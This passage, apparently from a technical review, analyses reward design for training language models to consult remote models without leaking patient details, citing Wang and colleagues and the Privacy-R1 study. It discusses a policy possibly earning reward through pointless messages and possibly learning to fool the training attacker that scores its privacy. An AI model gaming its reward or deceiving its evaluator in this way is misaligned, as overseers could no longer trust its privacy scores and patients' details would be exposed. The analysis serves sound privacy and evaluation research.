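They chose these values so that silence and a careful consultation earn about the same reward, which leaves accuracy to decide whether consulting is worthwhile. Without this adjustment, silence would have earned 0.19 more than a careful consultation. On the test set, a model trained to work alone had an accuracy of 0.562, compared with 0.592 for the full system. That gain of 0.03 is too small to offset 0.19, so the reward would have favoured silence even though consulting gives better answers. Training had no KL penalty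 to counteract this.

The fixed scores also create a smaller problem. A general question that reveals nothing about the patient earns the full 0.9, so the policy could gain 0.19 by sending a pointless message instead of none. There is no clear sign that it did. The policy consulted in 97 per cent of training episodes in a later comparison, but so did a policy rewarded only for accuracy, and the model is instructed to consult about every task.

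### Privacy without a loss of accuracy

With Gemma 4 12B as the local model, the trained system sent a personal detail in 0.9 per cent of test cases. An untrained version, instructed to protect privacy but without the memory, sent one in 94.3 per cent and was slightly less accurate. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the privacy terms, because training also improved the model's medical predictions.

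An ablation with a single remote consultant and a shorter training run separates the two effects. After about 130 steps, the policy trained with the full reward leaked a personal detail in 6.6 per cent of training episodes, against 40.1 per cent for the policy rewarded for accuracy alone. The median $k$ was 1,954 with the full reward and 20 without the privacy terms. In this range, the privacy terms did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 0.502 with them and 0.499 without. The policy leaked less because it changed what it sent, not because it consulted less.

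These ablation figures come from the training attacker, so they don't rule out the possibility that the policy had learned to fool it. For the main test, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a held-out attacker. After linking each patient's visits, it found a median of 3,588 matching patients, close to the training attacker's 3,758. Neither attacker narrowed any patient down to ten or fewer matches.

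The attackers' agreement is reassuring, but both follow the same prompt and look for the same kinds of facts, such as age, vital signs and the presenting complaint, so both could miss a rare medicine mentioned in a message. Discretion has no independent test, because the reward and the evaluation use the same word-matching rule. The rule counts an occupation as leaked only if its full title appears, so it would miss "teaches young children" as a description of a primary school teacher.

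How well the policy withheld personal information also depended on whether specialists asked for it during training. When Wang and colleagues trained the policy with specialists who never asked, it leaked personal information in 80.8 per cent of test cases once the specialists did ask. The discretion score was the same in both runs, but the easier training episodes gave the policy little practice at refusing.

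### Why rewarding linked anonymity failed

Because an outsider could link a patient's visits, Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding anonymity across the patient's first three visits together. This protected linked visits less well than rewarding each visit separately. In the ablation setting, linking visits narrowed 96 per cent of test patients to ten or fewer candidates, compared with 61 per cent under the per-visit reward. The policy trained this way also revealed more identifying facts per visit, 6.34 compared with 3.36.

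Wang and colleagues blame a missing learning signal. The untrained policy already narrowed most patients to a single match across three visits, and one revealing visit is enough to keep the number of matches low. If each visit has a 10 per cent chance of being discreet, all three are discreet in one of every thousand attempts, so fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain an example for GRPO to reinforce. If each visit is scored separately, 57 per cent of groups contain a discreet attempt at a given visit.

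This is failed optimisation. Over-optimisation would have raised the linked score while real anonymity stalled or fell, but the median linked $k$ in training stayed at 1 through step 120. The policy still learned other things in the same run, as the share of episodes that leaked a personal detail fell from 46 to 9 per cent. The per-visit reward measures the goal less directly, but it responds to every improvement, and making each visit less identifying also helps preserve anonymity when someone links the visits.

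### When training increases disclosure

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, used PPO for a narrower decision. A small network sends each sentence of a request either to a local model or to GPT-4o-mini. The reward is

$$R = \text{TaskGain} - \lambda L^2,$$

where TaskGain is 1 if a judge rates the final answer at least as good as the remote model's answer to the full request, and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the share of personal details sent. With the default $\lambda = 5$, sending 12 per cent of the details costs only 0.07, while sending all of them costs 5.

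Training started from a router that had learned to keep every sentence containing a personal detail local. On medical requests with Qwen2-7B as the local model, this router leaked 3.0 per cent of details and matched the remote model's quality 71.0 per cent of the time. PPO raised leakage to 12.0 per cent and the match rate to 88.4 per cent. The reward's designers intended this loss of privacy when a detail was useful enough. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 produced an ordinary trade-off, cutting leakage to 1.2 per cent and the match rate to 79.2 per cent. Keeping everything local would have given a match rate of 60.1 per cent.

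Hui and colleagues argue that squaring the leakage prevents disasters. With a linear penalty, the policy sent more than 80 per cent of the details in 16.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.1 per cent with the squared penalty, at nearly the same quality. But for the same $\lambda$, a linear penalty punishes every partial leak more than a squared one does, and a complete leak equally. If $\lambda$ was 5 in both runs, those large leaks alone lowered the linear policy's average reward by at least 0.65, to at most 0.23. Keeping everything local would have given a reward of 0.60, so the linear run probably failed to optimise its reward and is weak evidence about which penalty is safer.
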